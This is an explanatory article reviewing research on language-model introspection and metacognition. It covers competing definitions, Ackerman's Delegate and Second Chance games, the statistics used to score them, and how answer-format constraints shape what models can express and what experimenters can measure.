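# Measuring introspection in language models and how output-format constraints affect it

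## What introspection means for a language model, and why answer format matters

Introspection in a language model is access to facts about the model's own states or behaviour that does not come only from its training data or from text an outsider could read just as well. If a model could reliably report how sure it was of an answer, or what had led to it, developers and users would have an easy way to check its work. Asking a model about itself is a poor test of introspection, though. Models learn from vast amounts of human text, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so they can write a convincing account of their inner workings even if it is unrelated to what happens inside them.

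In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that the model had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the whole description was most likely mimicry of how human writers talk about their work. This is usually called confabulation, which means giving a plausible explanation of one's own behaviour that isn't based on access to its real cause.

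Fluent introspective text is not evidence for or against introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model that makes up some claims about itself may still get others right through genuine access to its internal states. Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem, and in each they must also decide whether the model may answer with one letter, one digit, a paragraph, or in any form. That decision affects what the model can express, how much computation it does before giving its answer, and what the experimenter can score.

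### Tokens, probabilities and confidence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In one forward pass, the network processes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is then added to the input for the next pass. A one-letter answer therefore takes one forward pass, while a hundred-token answer takes a hundred. The numbers the network computes during a pass are called activations, and researchers usually mean these when they refer to a model's internal states.

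At the end of a pass the network assigns every possible token a raw score, or logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question assigns logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 to the letters A to D, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are roughly 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A to 85%, and raising it to 2 reduces A to 43%. The software then samples, which means it picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. At temperature 0, it picks the most probable token.

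Answer entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Higher entropy means more uncertainty. The 61–22–8–8 split has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, and the maximum for four options is 2 bits. A split with 97% on one letter and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

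Measuring entropy does not show that a model introspects, because an experimenter can compute it from outside whether or not the model can use it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) notes that a model has no direct access to its output probabilities while it is choosing a token, because they come from the final layer of the network. It might have access to an earlier signal that correlates with them.

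### Four definitions

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately undemanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, accurate or not. It is introspective if it correctly describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state to the report. The elephant story fails because nothing suggests that the network's real workings produced its content. The definition leaves out the traditional idea that people know their own minds directly and with an authority nobody else has. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this even of humans, and hold that people work out their own states much as they work out other people's. The lightweight definition follows this view. Its main example is a model that writes a sentence and correctly judges from the style whether its temperature is high or low.

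Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks whether they have a fever. The answer is accurate and has the right causal history, but it is hardly introspection, because anyone in the room could have given it. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. A process counts as introspection only if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because someone with a copy of the network could in principle recompute every activation, which would leave the model with no advantage over an outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026)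 gives hunger as the human parallel. You know that you are hungry without consulting evidence, while other people must rely on your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspective knowledge as knowledge that originates from a model's internal states and is neither contained in its training data nor derived from it. Their 2025 version refers to facts about itself that a model could not derive, logically or inductively, from its training data alone, and turns this definition into a test with two models. Model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. GPT-4o's true statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" doesn't qualify, because the sentence is probably in its training data or its prompt. The fact that the second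 digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't qualify either, because many models can work it out. A fact about how M1 would respond to some unusual prompt might qualify.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that M2's failure on this test does not prove that the fact could not be derived. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the related concern that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies.

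Ackerman tests whether models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically, and the definition of introspection that goes with this approach has the most parts. The system must form a representation with a subject that refers to itself ("I"), an attitude such as believing or being unsure, and the internal state the attitude is about. "I know where the dish is" has this structure, unlike "many people would say yes." The representation must be truthful, meaning that it is really connected to the state, and the system must form it on the spot rather than recite a stored sentence about itself. The system must also be able to use the representation. All this must happen internally, which for a language model would strictly mean within one forward pass, though that restriction is open to dispute.

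The four definitions disagree about whether the temperature example, in which a model guesses its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote, counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan accept it. The definition from Binder and colleagues, as worded, also includes it, because the temperature belongs to the current conversation and no training data could contain it. Lindsey calls that wording too weak because it does not exclude what a model infers by reading its own output. Song and colleagues reject the example because anyone could read the same sentence and make the same guess. The strict form of the definition behind Ackerman's games also excludes it, because the information leaves the network as text before it comes back.

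Researchers disagree about whether a model's predicting its own answers counts as introspection. Binder and colleagues treat it as their main case. Lindsey would rather call it self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could predict its answers by silently simulating its own forward pass, which would give it privileged access without any representation of its states as states. They want evidence of second-order computation, meaning representations that are about the model's other representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passes a threshold. Such a rule could be accurate and causally direct without monitoring the state as such. Lindsey similarly requires a "metacognitive representation" and concedes that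 his experiments do not directly demonstrate one.

Zakharova goes further in *Missing the Subject* and argues that current models have no persisting subject for the states to belong to. If she is right, no test result could show introspection in them, so her objection is more about what to call the results than how to get them. Song and colleagues' definition is probably the most useful for interpreting experiments, because it implies a control that tests whether the model still does better than an outside observer with the same information and comparable computing power.

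### Asking a model, and watching what it does

Binder and colleagues and Lindsey both rely on self-reports. This is a problem because the words in a self-report carry their ordinary English meaning, and models have seen those words in many human self-descriptions. Ackerman instead sets a task that a model can do better if it knows its own states, and tests whether its choices reflect that knowledge. The idea comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their states.

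In 1995, J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first study of metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own cognition) in a non-human species. They trained a dolphin to choose one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, then added a third paddle that let it decline a trial and get an easy one instead. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, where the task was hardest. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, accepts this as metacognition in a broad sense but points out that the dolphin could have learned to decline whenever the tone fell in a certain range, without consulting its own uncertainty.

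Hampton distinguishes private mechanisms, which depend on privileged access, from public ones, which use information anybody could observe. You have to check your memory to tell a colleague whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. But if a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and the child's age, and your friend could guess about as well as you. In tests of language models, the public information consists of surface cues, such as a question's topic or length, from which anyone could guess its difficulty.

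Later animal studies added better controls. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five images in sequence and then asked which of two had come first. A monkey could decline the test and get one food pellet, or take it and get two pellets for a right answer and none for a wrong one. On a third of trials it had to take the test, which gave a baseline for accuracy. The monkeys declined more often on the harder tests, where the two images had appeared close together in the list, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

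In Ackerman's Delegate Game, which follows this opt-out design, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, the model must avoid its own earlier answer, which tests whether it can anticipate what it would say. In both games, a baseline test records what the model knows or would answer.

Hampton warns that when an animal can either answer or opt out, the two responses compete, so on a hard trial it may opt out merely because it isn't strongly inclined towards any answer. This warning is especially relevant to a language model whose next token may be either an answer letter or a symbol for "pass". If no letter scores highly, "pass" could score highest without any monitoring of uncertainty. Behavioural tests also share a limit with self-reports. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) note in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that it is hard to tell from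 behaviour whether an animal is merely uncertain or knows that it is.

### What an answer format fixes

An output-format constraint is an instruction or scoring rule that limits what the model may output. The most visible limit is on length. Constraints on length range from the single-letter instruction, which tells the model to output only the letter of its chosen answer, to no length limit at all. Each token requires a forward pass, so limiting length also limits computation.

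The experimenter may also fix the set of allowed answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations while it read one of nine numbered sentences and asked which sentence it was. The model had to answer with a digit from 1 to 9, so blind guessing would be right one time in nine. A yes/no question about whether anything had changed would have been less reliable, because earlier work they cite found that such alterations can push models towards answering "yes" in general, which can be mistaken for detection.

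Another format choice is whether to let the model write out its reasoning before its final answer. Binder and colleagues did not allow this, on the hypothesis that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it. Written reasoning gives the model more computation, but it also adds the model's own text to its input.

The order of a response matters for the same reason. In their temperature experiments, Song and colleagues had the model write a short paragraph of reflection and end with the single word HIGH or LOW. The paragraph was then part of the model's input and could influence the verdict. If the verdict had come first, the explanation could not have influenced it, though the model might have written the explanation to fit the verdict. When Lindsey injected a concept into a model's activations, he counted a response as introspective only if the model reported noticing something before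 it mentioned the concept. Once it had mentioned the concept, the model could have picked it up from its own text.

The last choice, which is not visible to the model, is whether to score sampled text or probabilities. Rubin and colleagues ran a single forward pass and took the digit with the highest logit, without having the model write anything. Ackerman used token probabilities where the provider returned them. Where it did not, he used the temperature-0 answer for large models and the answer frequencies over repeated samples for smaller ones. This choice can determine whether an effect is detected. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 40% on normal trials and 49% on trials where something has changed, with the rest on "no". At temperature 0 it would write "no" every time, so the text would show no effect even though the probability of "yes" had risen by nine percentage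 points.

A change of format can therefore alter the text a model produces, its measured performance, or both. A model that must answer with a single letter cannot write a sentence about its confidence, whatever its internal state. Such sentences may appear when the instruction is removed, but this shows only that the model now has room for them. Performance is measured separately, for example by whether the questions the model passes to a teammate are more often the ones it would have got wrong. Even a real change in the score can be hard to interpret. Song and colleagues reasonably excluded responses with no valid HIGH or LOW from part of their analysis, but if a looser format produces more unusable answers, the two scores no longer describe the same set of trials.

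## The Delegate Game: answering a question or handing it to a teammate

Ackerman published the Delegate Game in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The model's goal is for its team to answer as many hard questions correctly as possible, so it should hand its teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong and answer the rest.

### How a game runs

Each model first answers all the questions in a baseline test. Ackerman used 447 very hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions with short written answers from SimpleQA. A difference in results between the two sets could come from the subject or from the answer format, so he also made a version of each with the format swapped. GPSA removes the options from the GPQA questions, and SimpleMC gives each SimpleQA question four options, with the wrong options written by Claude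 Opus 4.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because each is a single letter. If a short answer did not exactly match the reference answer, three models from other companies judged it, and Ackerman dropped the trial if they reached no consensus. Average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice sets, where guessing gives 25%, and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer sets. Every model therefore had many questions it should answer itself and many it should hand to its teammate.

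| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3, Haiku 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (without thinking mode), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite (each with and without thinking mode), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| xAI | Grok 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat (V3) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 235B |

Ackerman counts 17 models but lists 16 names, two of which he ran in two modes. The oldest model came out in February 2024 and the newest in August 2025.

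The game has two phases, but Ackerman replaces the first with a constructed record of 50 earlier questions from the same set, which is included in the prompt. The record shows the model's own answers, copied from the baseline test, but not whether they were right. For the teammate, it shows only whether each answer was right. The model can therefore count how many questions the teammate got right, say 20 of 50, but has no such count for itself.

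In the second phase, the model sees a new question and either answers it or responds T to delegate it to the teammate. On the multiple-choice sets, the single-letter instruction applies and the model answers with a letter from A to D. On the short-answer sets, it writes its answer.

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Ackerman's first interim report on the game, describes a trial in which he added the missing right-or-wrong marks on the model's own answers to the record. On SimpleQA, models that had gained little or nothing from choosing their questions then gained a good deal. But success in that version is weak evidence of introspection, because anyone reading the record can see which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

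If the model's chance of getting a question right is $p$ and the teammate's accuracy is $t$, the model should answer when $p > t$ and delegate otherwise. Suppose the teammate is right 40% of the time, and the model has a 70% chance on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. The team scores 45% if the model answers everything, 40% if it delegates everything, and something in between if it delegates at random. If the model answers the first half and delegates the second, the team scores 55%. To score higher than either player alone, the model must distinguish the two halves at least partly.

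Ackerman used a teammate instead of a simpler option to pass. Models are trained on a lot of text about what people find hard, and Ackerman was worried that a model might pass on a question because it looks like one a person would pass on. The teammate's record gives the model other evidence of how hard the questions are. The teammate also helps check that models understood the game, since they should delegate more to a better teammate, and virtually all of them did.

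### Partial correlation

The interim reports mainly measured accuracy lift, which is the model's accuracy on the questions it kept minus its baseline accuracy on all the game questions. In the first round, on GPQA, a lift of 25 percentage points was typical among the models that succeeded. Ackerman's second interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes a flaw in this measure. Models sometimes answer a question differently in the game than at baseline, and a few lucky or unlucky changes alter the lift even though they have nothing to do with the choice to delegate.

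The final version instead uses the correlation between the model's decision on each question (1 if it answered, 0 if it delegated) and its baseline result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The correlation is positive if the model tended to answer the questions it had got right at baseline. If the model got half the questions right at baseline and delegated half of all questions, a correlation of 0.3 means that it answered 65% of the questions it had got right and 35% of those it had got wrong.

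A positive correlation could still come from surface cues, for instance if long questions are harder and the model simply delegates long questions. Partial correlation estimates what remains once a cue has been taken into account. Write $x$ for the decision, $y$ for the baseline result and $z$ for the cue:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the decision and the baseline result have a raw correlation of 0.35. The cue, coded so that higher values mean easier-looking questions, correlates 0.5 with the decision and 0.4 with the baseline result. The top of the fraction is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15, and the bottom is the square root of 0.75 × 0.84, or about 0.79. The result is about 0.19, so controlling for the cue removes nearly half of the raw correlation. With several cues, we predict $x$ and $y$ from all the cues together and then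 correlate the prediction errors.

Ackerman controlled for question length and the percentage of characters that are not letters. He also controlled for labels included in each question set, using scientific field and human-rated difficulty for GPQA, and topic and answer type for SimpleQA. Where a provider returned token probabilities, he added the model's guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right. The model chose one of seven ranges by letter, and he averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability of each letter.

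The second version of the measure replaces baseline correctness with the answer entropy at baseline. Unlike the correctness version, it doesn't penalize a model for answering when it is confidently wrong. The model's entropy is low in that case, so by answering it is using its own confidence signal properly. The entropy version works only for models that return probabilities, and only on the multiple-choice sets, because there is no obvious way to define entropy over free-form answers.

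### What the models did

Many models showed a statistically significant correlation with baseline correctness after the controls, but the highest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. Few models reached significance on all four sets. Neither the subject nor the answer format made a significant difference overall. More capable models, which were mostly the more recent ones, scored higher on every set, although the trend on SimpleMC fell just short of significance.

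Entropy predicted the decisions better. Most of the models with available probabilities had significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was close to 0.5. In the first interim report, which used fewer controls than the final version, an increase of one standard deviation in Grok 3's baseline entropy multiplied its odds of delegating on GPQA by about five.

Surface cues often predicted a model's decisions as well as its own record did, or better, and the models did not use these cues well. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more on the kinds of questions they were relatively good at. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, even though they did better than average on those questions at baseline. In the first interim report, Sonnet 3.5 kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, though its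 baseline accuracy on them was about average. Ackerman describes this as a tendency to "play a part", meaning to respond as a typical respondent might.

Controlling for a few cues doesn't rule out that the models relied on others. Singh and colleagues set a much stricter condition: a result shows privileged access only if nobody could have predicted it from the input alone. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* comes closest to testing this, in the version of the game where the record included marks on the model's own answers. Ackerman gave Sonnet 3.5's record to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had it guess whether Sonnet would get each new question right. Gemini's guesses predicted which questions Sonnet delegated. But Sonnet's baseline correctness improved the prediction even after he included those guesses and the other cues (P < 0.001), so Sonnet's choices reflected some information that Gemini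 lacked. In a similar analysis with surface controls, Grok 3's result fell just short of significance. A classifier trained on the question text to predict each model's mistakes would provide a stricter test than one other model's guesses.

Some models hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. To measure this bias, Ackerman combined two kinds of mistake into one score:

$$\text{bias} = \text{FPR} \times t - \text{FNR} \times (1 - t)$$

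FPR is the rate at which the model answered questions it had got wrong at baseline, FNR is the rate at which it delegated questions it had got right, and $t$ is the teammate's accuracy. Suppose FPR is 40% and FNR is 10%. If the teammate is right 90% of the time, the score is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, which indicates a strong bias towards answering. If the teammate is right 20% of the time, the same choices score zero, because delegating would seldom have helped. The score also depends on how well calibrated the model is, so Ackerman calculated a second version from token probabilities where he could.

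OpenAI's models were the most consistently biased towards answering. Ackerman tested four of them on two question sets, in two formats each, and found a significant bias in 15 of the 16 cases. He thinks this bias probably explains GPT-5's poor performance, and suspects it comes from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a chatbot's manner. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, the general pattern stayed the same when models could pass instead of delegating to a teammate, so misjudging the teammate wasn't the only cause.

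The demanding test is whether the team does better than its better player would have done alone. Only Sonnet 3.5 passed, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than the better player. So whatever the models knew about their own limits seldom improved the team's result, which they had been told to maximise.

### Passing, and simply stating confidence

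Ackerman also ran the Pass Game, the version without a teammate. The model gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, or it can pass. It should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is better than even. The results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game, but choices here depended more on the model's estimate of how hard people would find the question.

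He measured the difference with AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen passed or delegated question scores higher on a given measure than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure does not separate the two groups. For the estimate of difficulty for people, AUC was 0.07 higher in the Pass Game (P = 0.005). For baseline entropy, it was 0.036 higher in the Delegate Game, but this was only a trend (P = 0.057). Adding a teammate seems to have helped somewhat, since decisions in the Delegate Game tracked difficulty for people less closely.

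As the simplest alternative, Ackerman asked every model with available probabilities how confident it was of getting each question right. The model answered by choosing the letter for one of eight ranges, from "below 5%" to "above 90%". He averaged the ranges, weighting each by the probability of its letter, and compared the result with the probability that the model would answer the question in the game. In most cases, stated confidence followed surface cues more closely than the game decisions did, and baseline entropy less closely.

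On the multiple-choice sets, the model answers both tests with a single letter, so the game's advantage can't come from allowing longer answers. It may come from what the letters mean. A model can imitate how people state their confidence, but its training data doesn't associate T with being unsure of a chemistry question.

Another explanation, which requires no introspection, is the competition between responses that Hampton warned about. Suppose the network gives T, the delegate option, a logit of 1.5 on every question. When it gives A a logit of 3 and the other letters 0, it answers. When it gives all four letters 1, it delegates. Its decisions then track entropy very well, although no part of the network has assessed its confidence. This competition wouldn't help the model answer a separate question about its confidence. Ackerman tested a version in which the model first outputs only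 its decision, and the effect shrank but generally survived. Competition could therefore explain some of the difference between the game and stated confidence, but probably not the whole correlation with entropy.

### Why a low score can hide a usable signal

A correlation of 0.3 is not necessarily poor, because most models could not have got near 1 however accurately they predicted their own errors. If a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates only a tenth of all questions, every one from that half, the correlation between its decisions and its baseline results is only 0.33. A model that rarely delegates can therefore score low even if it has an excellent signal of which questions it would get wrong.

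Entropy scores also have a ceiling, because they compare a two-valued decision with entropy, which can take many values. If entropy followed a bell curve, a model that delegated exactly the half of the questions it was most uncertain about would score about 0.8, and one that delegated exactly the most uncertain tenth would score about 0.58. A score of nearly 0.5 is therefore fairly strong.

The signal may also be a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct. Ackerman measured how well the baseline probability of a model's chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones, and found AUCs between 0.5 and 0.75. Even at an AUC of 0.75, if right and wrong answers were equally common and their signals formed bell curves of equal width, the decisions of a model that used the signal perfectly would have a correlation with correctness of only about 0.37. The highest observed correlation, 0.3,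 is not far below that.

Controlling for surface cues may also lower a score unfairly. Long questions might make a model less certain, and if it delegates them for that reason, partial correlation removes some of the effect it is supposed to detect. Uncontrolled cues raise the score instead. The baseline is also an imperfect record of the model's state during the game. On questions they answered themselves, models changed their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, apparently just because the prompt was different. When Ackerman excluded the questions with changed answers, the stronger models' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

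Other experiments suggest that a model can have a much better confidence signal than its choices reveal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four numbered options, then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Calibrated confidence from the first round was the best predictor of abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty, of how easily relevant information could be retrieved, or of any of ten components summarising the question's meaning and structure. Those components are a broader control for surface cues than Ackerman's. Even so, a statistical model based on confidence alone explained only a modest part of the behaviour, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

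GPT-4o's confidence had an AUC of 0.90 in this experiment, well above Ackerman's range. One likely reason is that the wrong options were easier to rule out. For example, "Golden Gate" was an option in a question about who received an engineering award in 2010. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. If it had answered only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence, its accuracy would have been about 94%, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. Some of the shortfall may be due to changes of answer between rounds, and some to the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Even so, GPT-4o used much less of the information in its output probabilities than it could have.

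Kumaran and colleagues also found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials, and they added or subtracted it while the model chose whether to answer or abstain. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention. But because they sorted the trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, the direction could partly represent an inclination to abstain rather than confidence.

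The wording of the prompt can also hide a signal, so testing only one prompt might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a model cannot do a task. In the last part of the experiment, the models had to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Under the original prompt, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect on its choices. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

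### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published Delegate Game results for models released in 2026, so the available figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. The more capable models in that group did better, but results from related tests are too mixed to count on current models doing better still.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep it or withdraw it. The score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39 points and GPT-5.4 scored 28, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers and scored −1. More accurate models did not reliably score higher. This task is easier than the Delegate Game because the model can check the answer it has just given, as an outsider would.

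A further set of 72 questions came closer to Ackerman's design. Before answering, the model chose to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but don't use this to regulate their choices beforehand. However, their choices may also have been a good strategy given the payoffs. A hint earns at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, and Sonnet was accurate enough to earn 91% of the available credit. Ackerman's questions are better suited to testing whether models regulate their choices, because models often got them wrong.

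In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied reasoning models that could either answer a question or call a tool for help. They let a model reason about a problem, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning, and let it continue to a decision. The doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one for all nine open-weight models on both question sets, by a median of about 21 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences ranged from 53 to 70 points.

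They then compared each changed decision with the model's result when it had no tool. A change was well targeted if the model now called the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or now answered one it had solved alone. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, only two percentage points more than for a random selection of changes. Saxena and Upadhyay point out that the experiment doesn't measure introspection, because the inserted sentence was not the model's own judgement. But a model with a firm sense of which problems it could solve should have resisted the sentence when it was false, and these models mostly followed it.

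## The Second Chance Game: avoiding one's own earlier answer

A model may be able to tell how likely it is to get a question right without being able to tell which answer it would give, much as people with a word on the tip of their tongue are sure they know it but can't produce it. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tests whether models can anticipate which answer they would give. He shows the model a question from the baseline test again, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing it the earlier answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to anticipate what it would have said.

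Ackerman compares the game to retaking an old test when you have forgotten your answers but have a sheet showing which ones were wrong. You could look at each question, see what answer comes to mind, and pick another if the sheet shows you got that question wrong. In the game, the model is told its earlier answer was wrong even when it was right, so a model that follows the instruction will sometimes abandon a right answer.

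### The prompt

The multiple-choice prompt is a conversation in progress. It opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, which limits the output to the letter of the model's choice. The user then asks a question, such as when a designer took up a post at a museum of wood type, with four years as options. Ackerman has redacted the model's reply. The user's next message reads "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." and repeats the question and options. The single-letter instruction also appears each time the user asks the question, with the words "do NOT output any other text".

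If the earlier letter were visible, the model could avoid it just by reading it. Seeing the letter could also affect the model's choice in other ways. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested small models that had just seen a move fail. When the transcript contained the move itself, the move's new probability depended much less on its earlier probability. Moves the model would never have chosen became more likely, while its own likely mistakes became less likely but did not disappear. An abstract description of the failed move gave the same information without this effect. Hiding the earlier answer prevents this kind of copying in the Second Chance Game.

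The single-letter instruction also makes success stronger evidence of introspection, because the model has only one forward pass in which to arrive at its usual answer and move away from it. If it could write first, it might write that B looks right, infer that it must have chosen B last time, and choose C. Anyone reading the text could make the same inference. However, a model that fails under this instruction might only have needed more computation.

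### The neutral control and the normalised lift

Models often change their answers just because the prompt is different, as they did in the Delegate Game. To measure this, Ackerman ran each model on a neutral prompt that replaced the feedback with "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." and removed a line about the previous and new answers from the system prompt. This gives the model no reason to avoid its earlier answer, so any changes come from the new context.

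The score, called the normalised lift, compares the two change rates:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{100\% - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game. Its change rate rose by 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so its lift is 0.375. A model that went from 60% to 75% would get the same score, because it rose by 15 points out of a possible 40. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1. A negative score means the model repeated itself more often in the game than under the neutral prompt.

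A model can achieve a high lift without anticipating its answer. If it ignored the question and picked one of the four letters at random, it would avoid its earlier letter 75% of the time. With a neutral change rate of 20%, that gives a lift of about 0.69, which is higher than any model achieved. Ackerman therefore needed other evidence to distinguish self-modelling (anticipating one's own answer) from cruder ways of changing an answer.

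### Three ways to change an answer without anticipating it

Random choice is the easiest explanation to rule out. A model choosing at random should correctly answer only about a quarter of the questions it got wrong at baseline. Nearly all models did significantly better than that, including every model whose change rate had risen, so their new answers reflected some knowledge of the subject.

A model could also avoid its earlier answer by choosing an option that looks clearly wrong, because the earlier answer probably looked right. To test this, Ackerman examined the trials on which a model changed its answer. A model that excludes its first choice and then picks the best remaining option should usually move to the option with the second-highest baseline probability. A random choice among the three other options would select it about a third of the time. The four models in *Do frontier LLMs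 know what they know* chose it in 43.5% to 73.1% of these trials. GPT-4o had both the lowest rate, on GPQA, and the highest, on SimpleMC.

In the final results, DeepSeek Chat and the two Gemini 2.5 models in thinking mode did not choose their second option significantly more often than chance. For the Gemini models, this may be a measurement problem. After written reasoning, they tend to put almost all their probability on one letter, so the order of the other three may mean little.

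The remaining possibility is that the model is just choosing more noisily. Noise can produce passing results on both previous tests, because a small disturbance is most likely to move a model to its second choice, which is often right. But noise should also spread the model's probability more widely across the answers, so Ackerman compared answer entropy in the game with the baseline. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, entropy fell on both multiple-choice sets for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and rose on both for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

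Ackerman isn't sure that models can add noise on purpose, because the redacted conversation might just confuse them. However, most of the models with raised entropy in the game did not have it under the neutral prompt, which has the same redaction and differs by only a few words. The increase therefore seems to come from telling the models that they were wrong or that they should change their answer.

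Raised entropy doesn't rule out self-modelling either. Suppose a model's baseline probabilities are 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%, an entropy of about 0.6 bits. If it identified its first choice perfectly and removed it, the other three options would rise to 40%, 30% and 30%, an entropy of about 1.6 bits. The model would fail the entropy test because this increase would be mistaken for added noise, even though it had modelled itself perfectly.

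### Which models passed

Ackerman applied these tests to 12 models, or versions of models, on the two multiple-choice sets. Two of the tests require token probabilities, so he left out most models that do not return them. In the table, "passed" means the change rate rose significantly and none of the three other strategies could explain the rise.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | Passed | Passed |
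| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no thinking | Passed | No significant lift |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking) | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant lift | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, thinking | Second choice not favoured | Second choice not favoured |
| DeepSeek Chat | No significant lift | Second choice not favoured |
| Claude Haiku 3 | No significant lift | No significant lift |

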